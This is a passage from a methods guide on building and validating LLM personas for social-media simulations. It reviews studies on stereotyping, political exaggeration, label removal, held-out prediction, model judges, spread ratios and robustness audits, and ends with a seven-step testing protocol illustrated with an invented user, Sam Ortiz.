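A model can portray the same group differently depending on how the prompt introduces it. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found three common ways of assigning a role. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), tell it to think of such a person, or present a short interview in which the persona has already answered questions about gender and ethnicity. They also found three ways of conveying the group: a plain description, a form-like phrase such as "a person of gender 'female'", or a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez".

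Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models wrote self-descriptions and social-media bios for 15 groups, defined by five ethnicities and three genders, and answered 100 survey questions for eight of those groups.

The main measure of stereotyping was the number of *marked words*, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group, here white people or men. "Resilience" and "strength" marked Black personas, "heritage" and "culture" marked most non-white groups, and "faith" marked Middle Eastern personas. Descriptions of white men used "beer", "stubble" and "computer". Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas generally had the most marked words and the least varied descriptions.

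Surnames and interviews reduced the number of marked words in all five models. In the regression for self-descriptions, using a surname instead of a plain description also cut the spread in marked words between groups by 41 to 57 per cent, depending on the model, and using an interview instead of a direct instruction cut it by 37 to 40 per cent. Changing "You are" to "Think of" had no significant effect.

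In the clearest case, some models wrote Hispanic personas' self-descriptions largely in another language, even though all the prompts were in English. The table gives the percentage of self-descriptions that a program classified as not English.

| How the prompt introduces a Hispanic persona | OLMo-2-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Hispanic woman" | 72.2 | 36.5 | 8.3 |
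| "Think of a Hispanic woman" | 98.8 | 69.5 | 2.8 |
| Interview stating ethnicity and gender | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| Direct instruction with a title and surname | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most simulators use the form in the first row. The interview solved the problem for the two larger models in the table but made it slightly worse for the smallest, so a format that works on one model may not work on another.

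A lower count of marked words is not always an improvement, since a model that ignored the persona completely would produce none. Lutz and colleagues argue that self-descriptions should not differ by race or gender alone, but Gayo-Avello found that men's and women's real bios do differ somewhat.

The gains were small on the survey questions, where the models' answers can be compared with people's. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the interview format reduced the average distance from real opinions from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt described the group in words. The distance for random answers was 0.25. Surnames made no difference to the distance. Two of the largest models did worse than random answers, largely because they put almost all the probability on one option. Llama-3.3-70B gave a single answer a probability above 0.999 in 88 per cent of cases.

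### How agents exaggerate one person's politics

A persona with no group labels can still caricature its user. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, studied this with 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election. Six models, one larger and one smaller from each of Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, replied to posts that these users had themselves answered.

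One version of the prompt gave the model only a score for the user's politics, from −1 for strongly Democratic to 1 for strongly Republican. The other gave it the username, bio and 30 past posts, but no score. A classifier labelled each real and simulated reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

The share of DeepSeek's replies for Republican users that were pro-Republican rose from about 45 per cent with only the score to 95 per cent with the bio and posts. Over the same change, the share of its replies for neutral users that were neutral fell from 71 to 13 per cent. Both results come from the same shift towards taking sides, although the first looks like better imitation and the second like worse. Real partisans don't declare their party in every reply, so 95 per cent can be too high.

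The reply counts in the study's supplement show how much changed overall.

| Who wrote the replies | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3, score only | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3, bio and posts | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, score only | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, bio and posts | 42% | 36% | 22% |

With only the score, DeepSeek came close to the real totals but often gave individual users the wrong politics. With past posts, it usually put partisans on the correct side, but neutral replies almost disappeared. Gemini's replies instead became slightly more neutral when it was given the posts, so giving an agent more evidence doesn't always lead to exaggeration.

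The generated replies also differed from real ones in style. Among pro-Democratic replies, 13 per cent of the real ones contained an emoji and 4 per cent a hashtag. With only the score, DeepSeek V3 put an emoji in 39 per cent of its replies and a hashtag in 83 per cent. With past posts as well, the emoji share rose to 66 per cent and the hashtag share fell to 71 per cent, and the rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common as in real replies.

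### Toxicity and the left-right difference

Nudo and colleagues also scored each reply for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to drive someone out of a discussion. About 5 per cent of the human replies counted as toxic. Agents given only a political score produced few toxic replies, but Google's models exceeded the human rate when they were also given past posts.

A second measure compared the toxicity of each simulated reply with that of the 30 posts in its own prompt. A reply at least as toxic as 24 of the 30 is at the 80th percentile. If an agent reproduced its user's usual range of toxicity, its replies would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Most models' replies were concentrated above the 50th percentile. Google's models had a sharp peak at the 100th, where a reply is at least as toxic as the most toxic post in the prompt. One furious post among 30 may therefore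 influence an agent far out of proportion to its share of the prompt. Percentiles for the real replies would make the comparison stronger, because people may also reply more rudely in heated threads.

The study reports that models caricatured both right-leaning and left-leaning users, but right-leaning ones more consistently. The size of this gap seems to depend on the measure, since the models exaggerated the use of politically charged hashtags only slightly more in Republican replies than in Democratic ones. DeepSeek produced too few neutral replies overall, and pro-Democratic replies made up nearly all of the shortfall. A simulation could therefore contain Republicans who sound too extreme and too many users who sound like Democrats, and these errors would not cancel out.

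The design leaves the cause of the exaggeration uncertain because the second prompt both added the posts and removed the score. All the posts came from a collection about the election, and Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that users' general posts might have given different results. If a user mostly writes about gardening, a prompt containing 30 of their posts about Trump and Harris would leave that out.

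Other simulations have understated people's traits instead of exaggerating them. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), agents calibrated on real data wrote in too neutral a style and converged on neutral positions. An agent may also be more uniform than the person it imitates. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that individual real users varied more across their conversations than simulated users did. Sam jokes about her feet at work and may be gloomy about Leeds United, and her agent could miss that difference in tone without exaggerating anything.

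### Removing labels

The simplest remedy is to delete labels that the simulation doesn't need. Michailidis and colleagues tested this by giving agents a questionnaire before any of them interacted. When the agents had their full personas, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other party was about 15 points wider, on a 100-point scale, than it was for the American survey respondents the personas were based on.

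Deleting the lists of loved and hated people and groups brought the agents' ratings to the level of real people's. But Democratic agents still described all Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents said the same of Democrats. Those judgements softened only when the team also deleted the agents' party, but then the gap in ratings was smaller than among real people. Other models, including GPT-5.4 mini, gave consistent results. Each deletion corrected one answer but could make another less accurate, so there may be no set of labels that is right for every question.

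Adding harmless facts did not weaken the effect of the political ones. When the team gave half the agents the line "You love soccer" and half "You hate soccer", political division in the simulation stayed the same. Stating that a user avoids a subject may even backfire. Michailidis and colleagues cite evidence that a line such as "You never talk about politics" can draw the model's attention to the topic. Sam's persona accurately states that none of her 38 posts were about politics, but a researcher should run her agent with and without that line before keeping it.

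### Using names instead of labels

Wang and colleagues also replaced labels with names associated with a group in census data, such as "Darnell Pierre" for a Black man. In most models, this brought the answers for Black men and Black women closer to what members of those groups had written, though the answers still did not fully match. White names helped less. Together with the drop in marked words that Lutz and colleagues found, this is fairly good evidence that names lead to less stereotyping than labels.

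But a name is an unreliable way to convey a group. In Lutz and colleagues' tests, a model turned "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", whose surname is associated with Black Americans, into a history enthusiast from Paris. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) warns that conclusions about a group can change with the names a researcher chooses. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found similar inconsistency between names, labels and conversation histories, but it tested how models treat their users, not how they play a role.

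Personas made from real accounts usually include a name, which can suggest ethnicity or gender even after a researcher removes explicit demographic labels. "You are Sam Ortiz" may suggest a Hispanic woman, a Hispanic man or neither. Replacing the name to protect Sam's privacy changes what the prompt suggests, since "Sam Baker" has its own associations. To test for this effect, a researcher can run the same persona under several surnames. If the agent's opinions change with the surname, they don't come from Sam's bio and posts.

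### Choosing posts in proportion

If an agent imitates whatever stands out in its prompt, choosing example posts in proportion to how often the user writes about each subject should reduce exaggeration. For Sam, a set of ten examples would have six posts about football, two about work and two about other subjects. A program that picked the posts most relevant to a nurses' strike would probably choose all nine of Sam's work posts, producing a persona who seems interested only in the hospital.

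The case for proportional sampling rests on Nudo and colleagues' results and their caution about using only political posts. They did not compare proportional sampling with using political posts alone. A simple experiment would give the same agents 30 election posts, then 30 drawn at random from everything the user wrote, and check whether the neutral replies return. The examples should match the user's tone as well as their subjects, because some replies closely followed the most toxic post. If Sam loses her temper in one post out of 38, a set of ten examples should usually contain no angry post.

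A small proportional sample may contain no posts about the simulation's topic if only one in 50 of a user's posts concerns it. The model will then have to guess the user's view. A researcher can add a post on the topic and state how rare such posts are.

### Using several personas for each group

The census-weighted simulation would include roughly 276 copies of Sam, which would make its women over 40 less varied even before a model generated any text. The direct solution is to collect more accounts from women over 40.

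Generating more personas or more answers with the same model helps much less. *The Chameleon's Limit* found that sampling additional personas did not make up for the missing variety. According to the study of moral judgements, 1,000 answers from one model are repeated samples from one system, not answers from 1,000 independent respondents. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), giving under-represented personas a larger share of a discussion did not widen the discussion's overall range of meaning. Basing agents on different real accounts at least gives them different evidence to start from, although the model may still make them too similar.

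If variety is the only aim, demographic labels are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues asked models open questions, such as what harm might come from an app for renting other people's personalities, and measured how widely the answers varied. Short invented personas, with details such as a cat named George and a favourite meal of chicken and rice, usually produced more varied answers than race, gender or age did. Even star signs produced widely varied answers on some models. The team did not compare these answers with people's, so the result does not show that they vary as people's answers do.

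Automatic stereotype filters are less useful than their test scores make them look. Wu and colleagues trained a detector that flags stereotypes sentence by sentence, and it scored 99 per cent on sentences about Down syndrome. But the test included only 34 such sentences, and GPT-4 had written most of the Down syndrome examples in the data by expanding 30 originals. A filter that checks one sentence at a time also can't detect flattening, because a sentence that is harmless in one persona becomes a problem only when it appears in hundreds.

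### Why some demographic details should stay

Without demographic labels, a model's judgements still match some groups' views more than others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared models' judgements with those of human annotators from different groups. When the prompt contained no demographic profile, every instruction-tuned model agreed more with white annotators than with Black or Asian ones, and more with college-educated annotators than with less educated ones. Gender made almost no difference. If agents on a simulated platform behave the same way, deleting ethnicity and education from 1,000 personas would move many of the agents towards the opinions of white graduates.

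Identity can also be part of the behaviour under study. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), models took part in a group task in which people had chosen a leader. Gemini and GPT models matched the human groups' choices less well when the researchers removed information about the members' identities. People had used that information, sometimes unfairly, so a simulation without it could not reproduce their bias. A Claude model's choices were closer to the best possible ones than to the human ones, which is an error in a simulation of people, even though it would be welcome in an assistant.

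The reasons for keeping demographics apply only to correct labels, and a model's guesses about small groups are often wrong.

Sam's persona should keep "ICU nurse" and "mum", because she chose to say both in public. It should leave out "Hispanic". "Woman" is less clear, because the researcher's code derived it from "Mum" and the persona could use her word instead. A study of how men and women respond to a feed still needs gender in the data file so the researcher can group the results by it, but the prompt doesn't have to include it. If Sam's agent gives the same replies with and without the word "woman", the persona can omit it. If the replies differ, only her real posts, or answers from women like her, can show which version is more accurate.

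## Testing personas before relying on them

A persona can read well and contain no obvious stereotype, yet produce an agent that behaves nothing like the account's owner. Four tests can reveal this: whether every claim in the persona traces to evidence, whether the agent predicts what its user did next, whether groups of agents match groups of people, and whether the simulation's result holds when the wording or the model changes. The researcher should write down a pass condition for each test before the first run, because it is easy to loosen the conditions after seeing the results.

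### Tracing each claim to the record

A persona passes this test if every line has a quotation or count as evidence and a human reader agrees that the evidence supports the line. For Sam Ortiz, the line "ICU nurse" passes but "resilient" does not.

Nobody can read every line of 10,000 personas, so the researcher checks a random sample. If a reader finds no unsupported claim in 300 lines, probably fewer than 1 per cent of all lines contain one (3 ÷ 300, a standard rule of thumb for samples without errors). Passing this check shows only that the personas are faithful to the record, and the agent may still ignore them.

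### Predicting held-out posts

*Held-out posts* are real posts that the researcher keeps out of the persona and uses to test the agent. They should be the user's latest posts, so that everything in the persona predates a cut-off date. For Sam, the researcher could build the persona from her first 28 posts and hold out the last ten. Her bio dates from 31 May, after those ten posts, so a strict test needs a copy from before them. Replies are easier to test than original posts, because the researcher can show the agent the same message that the user answered.

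Ten posts are too few to judge Sam's agent on its own, so the test evaluates the method of building personas across hundreds of users. The method passes if its agents predict better than several simpler alternatives by more than chance would explain.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, show why the alternatives matter. They gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 survey questions and had it answer new questions as that person. The new questions covered 164 outcomes in 19 studies. For each answer, they calculated

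accuracy = 1 − (distance between the agent's answer and the person's ÷ length of the scale)

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A prompt with no personal details | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers score. The 500 answers improved on demographics by only 0.002, which could be due to chance. These demographics included party and ideology, so they are a harder baseline to beat than the demographics most social-media accounts could supply.

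The correlation improved more because it measures whether the agents rank people correctly. If two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale, agents that know only the demographics might both answer 3, while agents with full personas might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the full personas show which person scored higher. Researchers need better correlation to compare users and better accuracy to predict their actual answers.

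The baselines should also include a constant answer, since always answering "retweet" was right more often than HiSim's agents were. The Synthia study lacks a demographics-only baseline.

### Swapping in another user's persona

If Sam's agent predicts her posts equally well with a stranger's persona, her own persona adds nothing specific to her. The result of this test depends heavily on which stranger is chosen. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a model sort news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user's history. They then replaced that history with others and measured how many percentage points accuracy fell.

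| Replacement history | Users seen in training | Users not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| A random user's | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| A similar user's | 3.6 | 0.65 |
| A mixture of other users' articles in the same categories | 0.9 | −0.4 |

The first column comes from the main experiment and the second from models trained on half the users and tested on the other half. Most of the apparent benefit of having the right user's history came from having the right topics. For new users, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was too small to distinguish from zero.

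Sorting news is a different task from posting, but the same problem would affect a test of Sam's persona. Replacing it with a cryptocurrency trader's would make the agent worse only because it would stop mentioning football. A fairer replacement is the persona of another Leeds United fan who posts about as often. The two personas should also be the same length, a rule that *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (2026) applies so that extra text cannot explain a gain.

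Romanova and colleagues found a similar problem with the no-persona baseline. Hiding the history from a model trained to use it lowered performance by 4.8 points, but a model trained without any history performed only 2.3 points worse than the one with history. The larger drop partly reflects how poorly a model performs when its usual input is missing. This problem matters more for researchers who train their own models than for those who only write prompts.

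Topic also matters more than persona when researchers compare sets of comments. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, the difference between agents' comments and held-out human comments on the same post was 0.0442 with full personas, 0.0483 with writing style only and 0.0498 with demographics only, where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.2263 when the human comments came from other posts. Using the full persona reduced the difference, but far less than comparing comments on the same post did. Reporting only the 0.0442 makes the personas look more useful than they are.

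### How well agents imitate individual users

In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tested how well a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, could imitate political posts from X in English and German. The model wrote posts as politicians and replies as ordinary users. They gave one version only a prompt, which for replies included examples of the user's past exchanges. They gave the other a prompt and also *fine-tuned* it, meaning they trained it further on real posts or replies. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts.

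| Task | Prompt only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 | 0.085 |
| English replies | 0.019 | 0.239 |
| German posts | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| German replies | 0.005 | 0.021 |

When the agents were given only a prompt, as in most simulators, their replies shared almost no wording with those of the real users. Their BLEU scores, which measure shared wording, were low partly because two replies can make the same point in different words. But the fine-tuned English replies were also closer in meaning to the real ones. Their high BLEU score may be partly due to the sample, which included only the most active users, some of whom may repeat stock phrases. Fine-tuning improved the German replies little, so a good result in one language is not evidence of a good result in another. Münker and colleagues recommend testing a simulation in the setting where it will be used.

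They also trained a classifier to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 97.8 per cent of the time in English and about 70 per cent in German. Half of the test cases were real replies, but people ignore most of the posts they see. If a user answers one post in 100, the English classifier would predict about 32 replies per 1,000 posts, and only ten would be real. The team also counted every unanswered post as one the user had chosen to ignore, although users may never have seen many of these posts.

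*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 test cases in each language. Each contains three posts with one user's replies, a fourth post, and the user's real reply to it, which a model has to predict. Unlike the 2025 study, this one removed the most frequent repliers and tested the model, Qwen3 8B, on users whose replies it had not seen in training.

Fine-tuning again made the replies more like human ones. In English, their similarity on features such as sentence length and vocabulary rose from 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 means identical profiles. The prompted replies had more elaborate sentences and more positive emotion than human replies. A program trained to classify replies as human, prompted or fine-tuned identified the prompted ones best, with an F1 score of 0.80 in English and 0.83 in German. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect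 score is 1.) The program scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on human and fine-tuned replies.

The similarity scores compare the average features of all the replies in each set, so swapping the replies the model wrote for Sam and another user would not change them. The scores measure whether the replies look human. A test of whether each agent resembles its own user must compare the agent's reply with the one that user wrote, and the published cases contain the data needed to do this.

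### Predicting whom a user answers, and how

PsyMemBehav, the collection of 5.57 million actions, supports a broader test. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a user's profile, five relevant past actions and a discussion thread. The model had to choose which post or comment the user responded to, decide whether the response was a comment, a like or a repost, and write the text if it was a comment. Training excluded the 862 users set aside for validation and testing.

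| Model | Correct target | Correct action | Comment quality, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, no further training | 47.9% | 56.6% | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.5% | 66.1% | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained by Zhang and colleagues | 65.3% | 71.4% | 59.7 |

Training on real behaviour allowed a fairly small model to overtake GPT-5.4. But every model in the table received the same profiles and memories, so the comparison shows which model used them best, not how much the profiles helped. The ablations are more informative on that point. Removing either half of the profile made a smaller model worse at picking targets, but lowered its share of correct actions by only about one percentage point, from 53.6 per cent. The comparison also has no baselines that use another user's profile or always give the same answer. If most recorded actions were comments, a program that always chose "comment"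 might do well.

Every test case begins with an action the user took, so the tests don't measure whether a model can predict if a user will act at all. A simulation that uses such a model still needs a scheduler to keep users who rarely act from acting too often.

Held-out posts do little to test whether an agent's opinions change as its user's would, because few people announce a change of mind. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recorded the opinions of 391 people in Britain before and after they read Reddit comments, and compared each person with an agent built from that person's demographics and personality. Given the person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no systematic lean in either direction, although the size of their errors for individuals varied considerably. Pohl and colleagues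 conclude that such simulations are unreliable without realistic starting opinions. Sam's posts contain no political opinions, so nobody can use her agent to study how a debate would change her vote.

### Why a model's approval is weak evidence

Asking another language model whether an agent's posts are plausible takes less effort than any of these tests, but this judge is given only the persona and the post. If Sam's persona wrongly calls her a Labour voter, the judge will approve a post cheering on a strike because it fits the persona. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the writer, as two labelling models can.

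Model judges and people often disagree even about simple impressions. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of misinformation, people's ratings of how trustworthy 180 model-written texts seemed had a correlation of only 0.22 with a model judge's scores. Annotators also compared pairs of texts in which the judge had accepted one and rejected the other. In 46 pairs, two annotators agreed on which text was better, and they chose the accepted one 29 times, which is not reliably better than chance.

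The comment-quality scores in the PsyMemBehav table also come from a judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Zhang and colleagues compared its scores with human ones on 150 cases and found nearly equal averages, 55.5 and 54.4. Similar averages do not show that the judge and people agreed on individual cases. If people gave two comments 20 and 80 and the judge gave them 80 and 20, both averages would be 50. More reassuringly, judges based on four different models all ranked the trained model first, so its lead is not specific to one judge.

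Zhang and colleagues also had a model infer a profile from each agent's posts and compare it with the profile the agent had received. The trained model scored about 80 out of 100. This score measures how closely the agent followed the profile it received, which could be wrong about the user because a model had inferred it too.

A model judge is still useful for finding contradictions, such as a persona that has a child in one line and no children in the next. A researcher who wants to use it for more than that should first measure how often it agrees with people about individual posts, and should never count its approval as a pass on the prediction test.

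### Matching averages and spread

Agents can fail as individuals and still be useful as a group if their errors cancel out. The group test compares agents with real members of each group on two figures, the average and the spread. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. Then

spread ratio = standard deviation of agents' answers ÷ standard deviation of people's answers

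A ratio of 1 means that agents differ from one another as much as people do, and a ratio below 1 means that they differ less. Suppose the owners of the ten accounts in the sample and their agents each rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they are to share a post about a nurses' strike.

| | Ratings | Average | Sum of squared distances from average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 4 | 36 | √(36 ÷ 9) = 2.00 |
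| Agents | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 | √(4 ÷ 9) = 0.67 |

The averages match, but the spread ratio is 0.67 ÷ 2.00, or 0.33. Three of the owners gave a 6 or 7 and would probably share the post. None of the agents gave a 6 or 7, so the post might never start to circulate in the simulation.

A reasonable pass condition is a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 within every group the study compares, and a limit on the difference between averages. Checking only the whole population can hide flattening within groups, because exaggerated gaps between groups increase the overall spread. The test also needs large samples. With ten people and ten agents, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.67. With 100 of each, the margin is still around 20 per cent either way.

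The average and the ratio would both be perfect even if the agents gave the owners' ten ratings in the wrong order, with Sam's agent giving somebody else's answer. Only the individual test can detect this error.

Peng, Gui and colleagues built simulated "twins" of real people from survey data, and the twins' answers usually varied less than those of real people. Their averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which the team compares to the error from asking only about ten people. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no persona (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale of 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a method that passes a test overall can still fail for the groups a study most needs.

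The main results used GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall. Any researcher can repeat the comparison with an empty persona. If agents give mostly the same answers with and without personas, the personas contribute little.

When personas simulate a social-media platform, the group test should cover their behaviour as well as their opinions. Zhang and colleagues let several agents continue real threads and measured what share of interacting pairs replied to each other. The share was 4.3 per cent in the real threads, 12.1 per cent with their trained model, 18.2 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 44.4 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Real people often answer a stranger and never hear back. The agents answered back more often, so a rumour has more chances to be challenged among them than on a real platform.

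### Rewording the persona

The remaining test reruns the simulation with changes that should not matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents choose whether to cooperate in each of ten rounds. Each agent gets three points if both cooperate and one point if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets five. The personas all described a strategic player who wanted as many points as possible, and differed only in layout.

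Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their personas were written as bullet lists than when they were written as plain prose. Changing the layout changed the cooperation rate by about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and one point with DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout made little difference.

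A game with two choices may exaggerate the problem, because a slight change in preference can reverse every decision. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network, where they varied the network and the feed but not the persona's layout. Lengthening the feed from five posts to ten strengthened the tendency to interact with like-minded users, but changing the length of the agents' memory made no significant difference. Researchers can't tell in advance which details matter, so they have to test them. For Sam, this means running the study with the template, the evidence-based summary and a bullet list of the same facts. The study passes if its result has the same direction and roughly the same size in all three versions.

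### Separating the model from the persona

When one model plays every user, its tendencies affect every agent, so a researcher can't distinguish the model's effects from those of the personas. To separate the two, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, divided a pool of personas into equal groups, had a different model play each group, and rotated the models among the groups in further runs.

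Suppose that Sam's posts get 12 comments each when model A plays her and 8 when model B does, while a cryptocurrency trader's posts get 11 with model A and 7 with model B. Changing the model changes the count by four for either persona, and changing the persona changes it by only one. If A had played only Sam and B only the trader, the researcher would have seen 12 against 7 and attributed the whole gap of five comments to Sam's persona.

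Roytburg and Ippolito ran 214 simulations, each using two to four models from a set of five open models of similar size. The table shows how much of the variation in comments per post each factor explained.

| Models in the simulation | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The same persona received 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss-20b played it and 8.9 when Magistral Small did. The agents followed their personas, but the model affected their writing more. From the wording of a post or comment, a classifier identified which of the five models had written it 92 per cent of the time. It identified which of the 43 personas had written it 33 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance.

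These personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and each consisted of an agent's bio and up to five of its posts. Real people's accounts may differ more from one another, which would increase the persona's share. The four-model simulations also used a narrower set of models and fewer random starting points than the other simulations, which may explain part of the jump to 31.7 per cent. Most of the variation came from neither the persona nor the model. The ranking of models also depended on the platform's rules. When the team removed a cap on each model's share of posts in one three-model simulation, the most prolific model filled the feed, and gpt-oss went from attracting extra comments to attracting too few.

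A researcher using a single model should repeat the study with models from other developers. If the conclusion changes, it reflects the model rather than the users.

### Removing parts of political personas

Michailidis and colleagues used *ablation*, rerunning a simulation with parts of the persona removed, to find out which statements divide a network. They built their personas from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, so the effect sizes may not carry over to personas built from social-media accounts. They ran 500 agents for 5,000 steps and repeated each version ten times with different random seeds. They used GPT-4o mini for the main results.

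The team removed three layers of partisan text in turn: the lists of people and groups the agent loves or hates, its party, and its past vote. Even the shortest version kept the agent's ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues it considered most important. The team compared two outcomes with real data. The *feeling gap* is the difference between agents' ratings of their own party and the other party. A *cross-party tie* is a follow between a Democrat and a Republican. In a real Twitter network of American state legislators, 21.5 per cent of ties were cross-party.

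| Persona | Feeling gap | Cross-party ties |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points wider than in the survey | Almost none |
| Without loves and hates | Matches the survey | Still almost none |
| Also without party | Narrower than in the survey | Republicans near the real rate, Democrats below it |
| Also without past vote | Narrower still | Democrats near the real rate too |

No version matched every benchmark. A researcher who checked only the feeling gap would have stopped after deleting the statements of love and hate, and kept a network in which the parties hardly ever followed each other. Removing those statements from only the public bios barely changed the network.

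The benchmarks are imperfect. Legislators have their own reasons to follow opponents, and the other real network in the study consisted of people who followed politicians during the 2012 election. In that network, 33 per cent of liberals followed conservatives and 20 per cent of conservatives followed liberals. Among agents with the shortest personas, 46 per cent of Democrats and 22 per cent of Republicans answered in a questionnaire that they would follow someone from the other party. This imbalance resembles the real one, but possibly by accident, because an experiment on Twitter found that both sides favoured their own party equally.

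The team does not recommend any of the shortened personas as the correct one. Choosing the version closest to a benchmark would only fit the simulation to that number. The ablation is useful because it shows which sentences produce the result, so a researcher can ask whether those sentences should have that much influence.

Each kind of persona needs its own ablations. For Sam's, the researcher could remove the job and the quoted joke, one at a time, in addition to the line about politics and any activity tier.

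### A one-page protocol

The protocol below combines the tests above with Michailidis and colleagues' eight-point checklist for reporting personas. The numerical limits are conventions, and a study with more at stake should use stricter ones.

| Step | What the researcher does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish | Releases the persona template, the public-bio template and the rules that turn data into sentences, and states which lines should affect behaviour | Another team could build the same personas from the same records |
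| 2. Trace | Checks a random sample of lines against the record | No unsupported claim in 300 lines |
| 3. Predict | Tests agents on later posts and actions by users not used to develop the method | Better than a constant answer, no persona, demographics alone and a similar user's persona of equal length |
| 4. Match | Compares agents with people in each group, on several real findings | Averages within the chosen limit, spread ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 |
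| 5. Ablate | Removes parts of the persona and the bio, singly and together, with at least ten random seeds | The conclusion does not depend on a guessed line |
| 6. Reword and replace | Tries three layouts and models from at least three developers | The conclusion keeps its direction and rough size |
| 7. Isolate | Changes only the feature under study, such as the feed, and keeps the personas fixed | The effect is larger than the variation between seeds |

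Researchers can publish the templates with invented examples such as Sam's instead of real people's personas.

Few studies can include every step, and not every use needs them all. Ye and colleagues ask for stronger checks as the purpose moves from exploring an idea to explaining why something happens to advising on policy. For personas, this implies the following limits.

| Evidence | What it permits | What it does not permit |
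|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | Testing the simulator's software | Any statement about people |
| Also a second layout, model and seed | Suggesting hypotheses to test on people | Reporting the simulated result as a finding |
| Steps 1 to 3 | Predicting the tested kind of behaviour for similar users, on the same platform and in the same language | Estimates for a whole population |
| Steps 1, 2 and 4 | Estimating the tested group figures | Statements about any one user |
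| Steps 1, 2 and 4 to 7 | Proposing an explanation for a group-level result | Predicting the size of a real effect |
| All seven, plus a match with a real experiment on a similar change | Choosing which platform change to try first on real users | Introducing the change without a trial |

A method can pass step 4 but fail step 3. Its agents could then help estimate how nurses as a group respond to a new feed, but nobody should present posts by Sam's agent as what Sam would have written.
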